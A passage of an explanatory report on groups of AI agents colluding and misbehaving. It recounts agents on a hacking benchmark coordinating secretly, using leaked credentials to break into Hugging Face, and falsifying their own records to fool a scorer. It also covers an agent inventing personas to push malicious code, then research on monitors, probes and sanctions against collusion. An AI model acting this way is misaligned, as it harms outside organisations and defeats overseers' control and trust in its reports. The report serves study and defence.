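Agents often cited permission in their reasoning. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". The effect of changing the label is stronger evidence than these stated reasons, but it is also ambiguous, because "accepted" implies both that the cheat is tolerated and that it earns a pass. A header stating that the record was for information only slightly lowered GPT-4.1's cheating rate, from 86% to 80%. A note that the test was faulty lowered it to 44%, which suggests that some agents had mistaken the faulty test for a genuine requirement.

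People in groups also behave worse when each assumes that somebody else is responsible. Shen and colleagues saw signs of this in their teams of software agents. In one run, an agent asked a teammate to approve a method that would recommend as much misinformation as possible. The teammate had written a more balanced method itself but approved the request without objecting. Single agents given the same job mostly added explicit safeguards, while the teams almost never did.

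Diffused responsibility does not explain Vaid's results, though. Each agent had a whole problem to itself, and being in a large team was not enough to make most agents cheat. With an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 did so. Diffused responsibility probably matters more in teams like Shen's, where a manager divides up the work.

Copies of the same model may all cheat when given the same opportunity, without influencing each other, and to an observer this would look much like contagion. Anderson points out that one feature of a shared codebase or website could trigger the same behavior in every agent that works there. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion may already have been looking for ways to cheat when they found their peers' messages.

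Shared weights can't fully explain the spread either. Copies of GPT-4.1 rarely cheated until Vaid showed them a cheat, and the goals in Das's study also passed between different models. In half of the pairs tested, a note worked at least as well on a different model as on a copy of the model that wrote it. Some models acted on another model's notes more often than on notes from their own copies, mainly because the other model was more likely to write the goal down.

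## Real incidents of tool misuse by groups of agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a longer technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Working for METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, they spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' messages and reasoning.

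### From a missing file to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. Each task identifies a software flaw that the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in its own sealed environment without internet access, but all could install software from the same internal store.

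The trouble began in training two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent whose task depended on a file it couldn't reach left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May agents had also found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both at about that time. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff saw no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report.

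On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the store. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The leaders handling the incident did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

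A day later, one agent worked out that its task was impossible, because the flaw it had to use could never reveal the flag. It saw that other agents were using the same store and left a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents soon found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, and submitting that flag would have earned full marks. But some agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flag. They spent days trying to deceive the scorer, although OpenAI's version had no such check.

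As part of that effort, agents searched for information about the scorer, which some thought Hugging Face might hold. On 10 July, one found working Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally made public, and shared them on the board. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. They ran commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of other internal data. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

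Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, so the attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked the agents out the next day. Wijk and colleagues don't know why those agents stopped. OpenAI became suspicious only on 19 July, when an alert went off about its own network, where agents were still active. It linked them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

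### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the board had little budget left. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task and far more budget arrived, received a file of notes from the first, and began handing out work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the second agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 agents they picked at random had received work that could be traced back to it.

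Agents took on different jobs, such as searching for credentials, maintaining shared tools or recruiting others. They also developed rules that let an agent claim a job, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. After one agent impersonated another by accident, several began signing their messages cryptographically.

These rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none came. Other agents overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause.

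Some agents volunteered for experiments on the scoring system that put their own tasks at risk. These experiments either could produce results only after the volunteer had submitted its answer and shut down, or were likely to leave it unable to finish its task. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget and sometimes pressed them hard to take part. One agent that wanted to back out was told that its score was already lost and that the test would "save hundreds", and it appears to have gone ahead.

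A single agent could not have run such experiments, however long it worked, so they are the best evidence in this case that the group had abilities its individual members lacked. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

At least some of the agents were willing to misuse outside accounts without the support of a group. On 13 May, when the first notes were only just appearing, an agent in training used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login to look for a missing file. Working together gave the agents much greater reach, but neither investigation compared the same agents with and without a message board, so nobody can say how far they would have got separately.

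### Why they joined, and who refused

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
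| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so most seem to have joined the attack without orders. Many had no clear idea how it would help them and hoped to find something useful.

The agents generally knew that this was outside their task. One noted this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure, but resumed when a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although neither agent had any authority over Hugging Face's servers.

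More than 90% of the 533 agents that were on the board before the attack took part in it. That is close to the 94% of Vaid's agents that cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, but it is weaker evidence of contagion because agents usually discovered the board while looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task, as Anderson suspected. The great majority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board.

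Some agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. According to OpenAI, a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

The agents' judgments about what was acceptable could be odd. One suggested to the group that they email the owner of a private dataset and politely ask for access. Another, which used the same name as the agent that had found the stolen logins, vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security).

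Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a human, and at most six of the roughly 1,300 whose records they examined considered it. Some of those decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. A few reported problems to the message board instead, as though the other agents were in charge. About a quarter of the agents in Google DeepMind's simulation had acted as whistleblowers, but the ExploitGym agents had no obvious place to send a complaint.

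### OpenAI's evidence on causes

Impossible tasks are the best-supported cause. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

Many of the tasks that were never solved were probably impossible, but some may not have been. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks can't be solved through the intended flaw. That is more than the 22% that were never solved, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer also accepted flags that models had obtained in other ways.

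An agent stops when it solves its task, but a stuck agent keeps running and has more time to stumble on the board. So some of the effect of difficulty may be an effect of time. OpenAI gave its agents different limits on how much they could reason, and those with higher limits were more likely to use the board. If the limits didn't depend on the task, this is fairly good evidence that long runs raise the risk. It doesn't show whether agents become more willing to break rules as they go on or just get more chances.

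The third cause, according to OpenAI, is that it had trained the research model behind about 95% of the agents to be persistent and to work with other agents. In some training tasks, a model could launch subagents to do part of a job and exchange messages with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes the model learned from this that collaborating helps, and then looked for other agents even when it didn't have the tool.

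A review of one training run fits this explanation. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* emphasises that training also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. One agent that had to recreate a program obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward.

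But the research model was also trained while the first message board existed, so it may have learned to use message boards directly rather than by generalising from its work with subagents. Training a similar model without the subagent tasks would help distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

At OpenAI, agents resumed the habit after the messages were lost, building a new board within three days of the rebuilt store coming online. They still had impossible tasks, a shared store and an incentive to score well. In Cahyono's verification game, by contrast, the reward had stopped, and wiping both agents' memories then ended their collusion.

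The incident also depended on choices about supervision. Two of OpenAI's usual protections were missing. One was its production set-up, which OpenAI later found could cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The other was a monitor of agents' reasoning, which would have raised the alarm over a day before the breach. The technical report calls the incident "an outlier scenario", but several of the conditions behind it are common. Companies often give agents long tasks, shared tools and instructions that turn out to be impossible to follow.

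### Were they after answers or the scorer?

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as a search for answers. Its blog post calls agents' attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver", and its technical report treats the intrusion as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that about 60% of the 100 agents in their sample mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

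The agents' situation favours the second view. Many already had the correct flag and were confident that no legitimate solution existed, so a stolen answer would have added little. OpenAI partly agrees, since its blog post also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the flag because of what they believed about the scorer. The evidence isn't enough to determine exactly how much each motive contributed, because most of the agents in the sample mentioned both, and a record of an earlier attempt could contain a solution as well as clues about scoring.

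The agents' motive affects what would have prevented the attack. Keeping solutions off the internet would have removed much of the temptation if the agents wanted answers, but would have done little if they wanted to get past an imagined check. Agents that knew the check didn't exist would probably have submitted their flags and stopped. OpenAI would then have had inflated test scores and no break-in to alert anyone to the problem.

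Wijk and colleagues see a general inclination to help peers in the way agents took risks for each other and often shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks. Self-interest doesn't fully explain the risks, since an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to wreck its own run. Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they were nearly out of budget or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, but other agents persuaded at least one to go ahead with a very large budget remaining. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model trained to collaborate, so it's unclear whether agents in a mixed group would help each other as much.

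### What the outside investigation left out

The agreement with OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own network and the quality of the company's response. OpenAI is therefore the only source for its explanation of how training contributed to the behaviour.

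OpenAI first gave the investigators records from about 285 agents, which contained only around 30% of the messages about the attack. The investigators asked for more, and on their third visit received a set that covered over 90% of the activity on the board. They discovered only then that about 7% of the agents had falsified small parts of their own records, apparently to test ways of fooling the scorer.

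The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and once failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive. The investigators checked what they could, but warn that their account may be too charitable or exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

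OpenAI could also remove confidential details before publication. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, these removals left out nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of their judgement calls. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) also pointed out what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

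### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a smaller incident in its own hacking tests. It had run seven models a total of 122 times on simulated networks, with the developers' safety filters off and internet access deliberately on. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

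In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so they are mainly evidence of what an agent will do alone. The group behaviour was more limited. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. As with the notes in Das's experiments, the agents built on each other's misconduct without conversing directly.

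Mythos 5 was not made by OpenAI, so agents' attempts to find collaborators can't be a peculiarity of one OpenAI training run, although its developer and OpenAI may train their models in similar ways. Impossible tasks again contributed, since faulty instructions led some agents to believe that they couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it can't yet say when they knew that they were dealing with real people.

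### A campaign that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers had used its Claude agents. BISI's *AI in State-Directed Influence* calls the campaign GTG-1002. Anthropic had discovered it that September, according to The Blaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*. Using extended role-playing, the hackers, who are thought to have links to China, first tricked Claude.

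People started this campaign and gave it its purpose, so it is evidence of deliberate misuse but provides little evidence about whether agents would organise such an attack themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and surveillance.

In both GTG-1002 and the Hugging Face attack, agents went along with harmful work after someone gave them a reason to think it was acceptable. The attackers in GTG-1002 had to invent a story to do this, whereas at OpenAI a "GO" from another agent could be enough.

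## Monitoring groups of agents

Two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board, but the staff let the test continue. So a monitor has to detect bad behaviour and give people a good enough reason to act.

A monitor can look at outcomes such as prices or finished work, the messages agents send each other, the reasoning they write before acting, or the activity inside the model, meaning the numbers it calculates while producing text. Messages and reasoning can reveal a plan before it does any harm. But agents can also collude without writing anything down, and it is rarely clear from an outcome alone what caused it.

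A monitor's results also depend on how many agents it considers at once. Suppose ten coding agents review each other's changes. If one agent approves nearly everything, its colleagues' work may be good. A check on pairs might show that two agents approve each other's work in seconds but take minutes over everyone else's. If agent A approves B's work, B approves C's and C approves A's, no two of them trade approvals, so only a check on all three together would reveal the pattern. But ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,013 possible groups of two or more. If no agents were colluding, a monitor that tested each group separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, would raise about 50 false alarms.

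### Comparing a team's result with the best one available

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, audit teams on tasks where the best possible result is known. They measure regret, the gap between the result a team achieved and the best one available. In one of their tasks, agents divide up software tickets. Here is a smaller version with invented numbers, in which each agent takes one ticket and no two agents may take the same one. The table shows the points the team earns for each choice:

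| | Payment page | Login page | Tests | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| **Agent B** | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| **Agent C** | 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The team earns the most, 21 points, if A takes the login page, B the tests and C the payment page. If A and B secretly agree to maximise their own combined points, A takes the payment page, B takes the tests, and B falsely tells C that the login page is also taken, so C settles for the documentation. A and B then earn 13 points together instead of 11, but the team earns only 15, so its regret is 6.

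A team could also lose six points through honest confusion, so Nakamura and colleagues calculate which agents bore the loss. For each agent, they hold the others' choices fixed and work out how many more points it could have earned. A and B could not have done better, but C could have earned 3 more by taking the login page. The coalition advantage is the average of this shortfall for agents outside the coalition minus the average for those inside it. It is 3 here and 0 in the best allocation. The auditor has to know which agents to suspect in order to calculate it.

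The researchers then gave two randomly chosen agents in each team a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with runs that had no private channel. They tested 19 models. A judge model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. The private channel raised the average score by 0.51, but it did not reliably increase the coalition advantage (average change +0.31, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper" because agents plan to collude in their messages but often don't act on those plans.

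Even the collusion on paper was mild, with scores rising by a full point or more for only two of the 19 models. The judge's instructions listed secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so the private channel alone may have raised the scores. The paper also reports that the pair gained an advantage in 11 of the 19 models (58%), close to the nine or ten expected by chance. GPT-4.1-mini showed a significant gain when the researchers ran it on 50 versions of the task, but they had picked it because it already looked collusive.

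By contrast, when the researchers told agents to maximise their pair's reward, the pair gained an advantage in 15 of the 19 models, and the judge's score rose by at least a point in 15. Some agents still failed to follow through. Kimi K2 agents gained little in one test, even when they chose first and better tickets were available. In such cases, a monitor that read only messages would have overestimated the damage, and one that looked only at results would have missed the attempt.

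### Testing prices for regret

Competing sellers have no shared goal, so a monitor can look at each seller's own profit instead. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose checking whether a seller could have earned more by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A competing seller should have little of this missed profit, or regret, because it already charges about the best price it can. A colluding seller passes up profit it could have made by undercutting its rivals.

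Keppo's two patient agents, for example, both settled on a price of $1.80. Under that market's demand formula, each earned about 33 cents per potential customer. Either could have earned 36 cents, or 11% more, by cutting its price to $1.61 while the other stayed at $1.80.

Hartline and colleagues define the seller's regret over *T* periods as

*R* = max over σ of (1/*T*) × Σ [*u*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

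Here *p*ₜ is the price the seller charged in period *t*, and *u*ₜ(*p*) is the profit it would have made in that period at price *p*. The rule σ replaces each price with another, for example every $1.80 with $1.61. The regulator looks for the most profitable rule.

A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned, but a colluding seller could pass it. In one of the paper's examples, a seller recognises customers who won't pay much and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would earn the seller more, because it would lose the benefit of telling its customers apart. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it fails the finer test. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) adds that a rival can manipulate a seller into charging high prices if the seller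 passes only the simpler test.

The test needs only one seller's records, but those records don't show what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. Hartline and colleagues propose making the seller occasionally charge a random price and log the probability of each one. If a price had a 2% chance of being picked, the regulator counts each sale at that price 50 times. A simple program can add the random prices to any pricing agent, whatever model it runs on.

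This takes an enormous amount of data. Suppose sellers choose from ten prices up to $2 and charge each at least 1% of the time. Under the paper's formula, a test strict enough to catch the $1.80 sellers with 95% confidence would need about 200 billion periods. The formula covers the worst case, so a better test might need far less, and Hartline and colleagues leave finding one to future work. The 2025 follow-up removes the need to try every price.

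A seller can also pass by pretending its costs are higher than they are. The regulator doesn't know the true cost, so it assumes whichever plausible cost makes the seller look best. In Keppo's market, a price of $1.80 would be a competitive response to a price of $1.80 if the product cost $1.38 to supply instead of $1.00. Hartline and colleagues accept this limitation because regulators already face it with human sellers.

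The test can also fail a seller that isn't colluding. Lee's Gemini agents that kept their price fixed at $3.00 had high regret, although they earned less than they would have under competition. This is a drawback if the audit is used as legal evidence of collusion, but buyers benefit from a test that detects high prices whatever their cause.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

Agents that run on language models usually write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can read it. Earlier pricing programs produced no such reasoning. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether agents' reasoning accurately explains their behaviour when they keep prices high. They ran nine models for 300 periods at a time in the market that Calvano and Keppo used. They used statistics to find which factors, such as the rival's last price, predicted an agent's behaviour, and had another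 model list the factors cited in the agent's reasoning. They then scored how well the two sets of factors matched, with 1 meaning a complete match.

Four of the nine models earned more than competitive profits with two sellers:

| Model | Profit index, two sellers | Profit index, three sellers | Match between reasoning and behaviour, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
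| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

GPT-5 had the most faithful reasoning of the nine models but still took more than half of the available gain from collusion. There was no significant link between how faithfully a model reasoned and how much it colluded, though nine models are too few to rule one out.

Lee and Park conclude that monitoring agents' reasoning can't be a safeguard on its own. Their paper's subtitle makes the stronger claim that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion", but they measured whether the reasoning was honest, not whether a monitor could detect collusion from it. An agent that colludes and honestly explains why should be easier to catch. The two Claude models stated cooperative intentions when they priced cooperatively, and Lee and Park write that a regulator could have identified the coordination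 from this reasoning alone.

The results are evidence against relying on a monitor that looks for dishonest reasoning and treats honest reasoning as safe. They also show that searching for cooperative language isn't enough, since Mistral 7B stayed slightly above competitive profits without using it.

### Looking inside the models

A monitor may find signs of collusion in a model's internal activity even if the agents write nothing incriminating. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to read a model's internal numbers and score how likely the agent is to be colluding. The monitor then combines all the agents' scores. Because it isn't known which agents might be working together, the monitor can pick the group for which collusion best explains the scores, or average over every possible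 group. No known method is best in all cases.

Rose and colleagues trained the probes on committee discussions in which they had instructed some agents to collude. They tested the probes on a blackjack game where colluding agents passed information about the cards through innocent-looking public signals. Claude models reading the transcripts could not tell the collusive games from the honest ones unless they had seen examples of that kind of signalling. With examples from the committee discussions, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 collusive games.

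The best probe-based method for each of four open-weight models had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen collusive game gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't measure the share of collusive games a monitor would catch, which also depends on the score needed to trigger an alert. Different methods did best on different tasks, and a company using probes would have to choose one before knowing which would work.

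Collusion that arises without instructions is harder for the probes to detect, and they worked only partly in simulations that other researchers had built to study it. In one simulation, agents put their coordination into words in just 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor that read messages would have missed nearly all of them. Probes may be most useful in such cases, but the evidence that they work is weakest there.

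Monitoring may also work less well when agents know about it. Rose and colleagues cite a follow-up in which Das and colleagues told colluding agents about the monitoring. The probes still ranked collusive runs above honest ones fairly well, but with a fixed alert threshold they sometimes caught far fewer collusive runs. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't usually have.

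### Why most alerts can be false

If collusion is rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents have 10,000 interactions, of which 1% are collusive. A monitor that detects 90% of collusion catches 90 of the 100 collusive interactions. If it wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 honest ones, it raises 495 false alarms. Only 90 of its 585 alerts, or about 15%, are correct.

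In general, if *b* is the share of interactions that are collusive, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is

*bd*/(*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

To make half the alerts correct in this example, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%. Using the monitor where collusion is more common also helps. If 10% of interactions were collusive, 67% of the same monitor's alerts would be correct.

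Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a monitor checks an honest team 20 times and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Rose and colleagues describe a way to limit this. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1 and raises the alarm only if the score reaches 20. After each new observation, it multiplies the score by how many times more likely that observation is if the agents are colluding than if they are honest. For an honest team, the score averages 1 however long the run lasts, so the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. This method usually takes longer to catch real collusion, and it needs a good model of how honest agents behave.

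Another remedy is to send every alert to a second monitor. If the second monitor has the same error rates as the first but its errors are independent, it confirms 81 of the 90 real cases and only about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so about 77% of the confirmed alerts are real. If it is a copy that makes exactly the same mistakes, it confirms all 585 alerts, and the share that are real stays at 15%.

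### Monitors that share the agents' weaknesses

Companies often use language models to monitor other language models, so a monitor may share the agents' blind spots or adopt their point of view, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in Wijk and colleagues' investigation.

A monitor built on the same model as the agents it watches can still be useful. Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini read the private messages of GPT-5.4-mini agents that they had told to collude. When the monitor spotted the agents dividing up tickets in private, it told the rest of the team. This cut the average coalition advantage from 3.8 to 0.4 over 40 pairs of runs. But the agents made no special effort to hide their plans from the monitor, and part of the effect may have come from warning the other agents.

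The monitor's capability also matters. When Nakamura and colleagues had the smaller GPT-5.4-nano judge the private-channel experiment, it reported less collusion than the stronger judges did. The stronger judges broadly agreed with each other, which could mean that they were accurate or that they made the same mistakes. Somewhat reassuringly, GPT-5.4 agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other on the simplest question, whether collusion had occurred. Measuring the effect of shared weaknesses would require comparing a monitor built on the agents' own model with an equally capable one from another company, which none of these tests did.

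Checking claims against facts avoids much of this problem. In another of Nakamura's experiments, colluding agents spread a false rumour that a colleague was unavailable for meetings, and other agents believed it in 8 of 40 cases. This fell to zero when every agent could see a tamper-proof record of the colleague's real availability.

### What OpenAI's monitors would have caught

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ran its auto-review system on records from some of the agents involved. In this system, a second model checks any action that needs special permission before the agent can carry it out, and either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. OpenAI says its reasoning monitor would also have issued an alert before the breach.

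These agents were unusually easy to monitor. OpenAI reports that they were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic scorer and showed little sign of trying to deceive human reviewers. Some tampered with their own records, but OpenAI found no case where this changed the logs that its monitors read. A break-in also takes many steps that an agent has to plan, whereas a pricing agent can keep its price high without planning. Success here is therefore weak evidence of how well the same monitor would detect tacit collusion.

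OpenAI knew what it was looking for when it ran these tests, and it doesn't report how often either system would have flagged harmless work. The rate of false alerts matters because OpenAI now sends the most severe alerts to staff at any hour and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule might well have stopped the test after the June alert. But if most alerts are false, staff will either pause a lot of harmless work or learn to dismiss alerts quickly.

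## Shared rules, sanctions and market design

Catching collusion changes what agents do only if getting caught costs them something. Suppose colluding brings an agent a gain *G*, and a monitor catches it with probability *q* and imposes a sanction *F*. An agent that cares only about profit will be deterred only if

*qF* > *G*

If an agent gains *G* = $40 by breaking a rule and the monitor catches one violation in four (*q* = 0.25), the sanction *F* must exceed $160 to deter it. If the monitor also punishes honest agents with probability *f*, the condition becomes (*q* − *f*)*F* > *G*, so no sanction is large enough when the monitor punishes honest agents as often as dishonest ones. In this example, a 5% false-alarm rate raises the required sanction to $200.

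The designers of a market can also shrink the gain itself, as batch auctions do by making a tiny lead in speed almost worthless.

### A public rulebook with enforcement

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, built a system that enforces published rules from outside the agents. It works in five steps:

1. Before the first round, the system publishes a "governance graph", which lists every status a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm can be active, warned, fined, suspended or credited (on its way back to good standing).
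2. Each round, a program called the Oracle checks the public market record for four warning signs: firms changing their output together, firms' output staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
3. If the record crosses a threshold, the Oracle opens a case. A second program, the Controller, changes the firm's status if the graph permits the move, and writes the evidence to a permanent log.
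4. Sanctions start with a warning. Fines then take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't produce anything for several rounds.
5. Warnings and suspensions expire, and two clean rounds earn a credit that reduces a fine. Before each decision, every firm sees its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

The researchers tested this in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms made the same two products, and each could make a different one more cheaply. They could collude by dividing the market, with each leaving one product to the other. Under the demand and costs used in the earlier study that this experiment copies, a competing firm would put about 64% of its output into the product it could make more cheaply. The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence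 of collusion) to 4 (severe), and a run got a 4 if even one firm put more than about 84% of its output into one product.

They ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs:

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
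| Runs graded 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written prohibition banned collusion and market division and mentioned possible monitoring, but firms that ignored it faced no penalty. GPT-5 Mini pairs even colluded more with it (3.60, against 2.93 without it). The enforced institution lowered the average grade in all six pairings. Publishing the rules was rarely enough, since the institution had to intervene in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

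The result is good evidence that agents respond to enforced rules, but weaker evidence that buyers benefited, because the grades measured the same behaviour that the Oracle punished, specialisation and market concentration. Firms were also advised in notices to diversify. A firm may save money by specialising in what it makes cheaply. Total profits fell by 16%, though the fines may account for some of that. The institution also gave firms regular feedback and advice, which the written prohibition did not. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines contributed.

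### Penalties that agents don't know about

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tried three remedies in the pricing market that Fish and colleagues used. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents competed for 300 periods, with seven runs for each combination of remedy and prompt. The table shows the results for the prompt that warned agents not to undermine profitability. In the last column, 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price:

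| Remedy | Average price | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 0.57 |
| Written warning about a regulator | $1.58 | 0.24 |
| Hidden damages | $1.51 | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices | $1.33 | −0.37 |

The hidden damages came from a program that tracked how far prices had stayed above the competitive level. It used this to set a probability of detection, multiplied that probability by a running total of each seller's recent overcharges, and subtracted the result from the profit the agent saw. The idea comes from the economist Joseph Harrington's model of cartels. In that model, a fixed fine doesn't lower the price an established cartel settles on, because the fine is the same however much the cartel overcharges. If damages grow with the overcharge, each further price increase raises the penalty the cartel risks.

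By Garra's formulas, two sellers that held the monopoly price would earn about 22% less after damages than if they competed. But if both charged $1.65, they would still earn about 21% more than under competition. The damages therefore leave moderate collusion more profitable than competing, yet the agents settled well below $1.65 on average. Nobody had told them about the damages, and Garra found no clear sign that they had noticed them, so they can't have been weighing a known penalty. They may have backed away from prices that seemed to earn less.

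An unexplained penalty had little effect on agents that were already approving each other's work without checking it. Garra's damages began after 25 periods, before prices had settled, so the timing of the penalties may explain the difference.

The third seller was a simple program that picked a random price close to $1.47 each period. Adding a seller lowers the competitive price to $1.39, and the agents charged less than that. But somebody would have to run this third business and supply its goods. Garra also questions whether regulators should want prices below the competitive level.

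The ranking of the three remedies is tentative because Garra used one model and the reported significance tests compare the two prompts under each remedy, not the remedies with each other. With the other prompt, which encouraged undercutting, agents charged only $1.40 without a remedy. Their prices were slightly higher with the warning ($1.45) and with the damages ($1.43).

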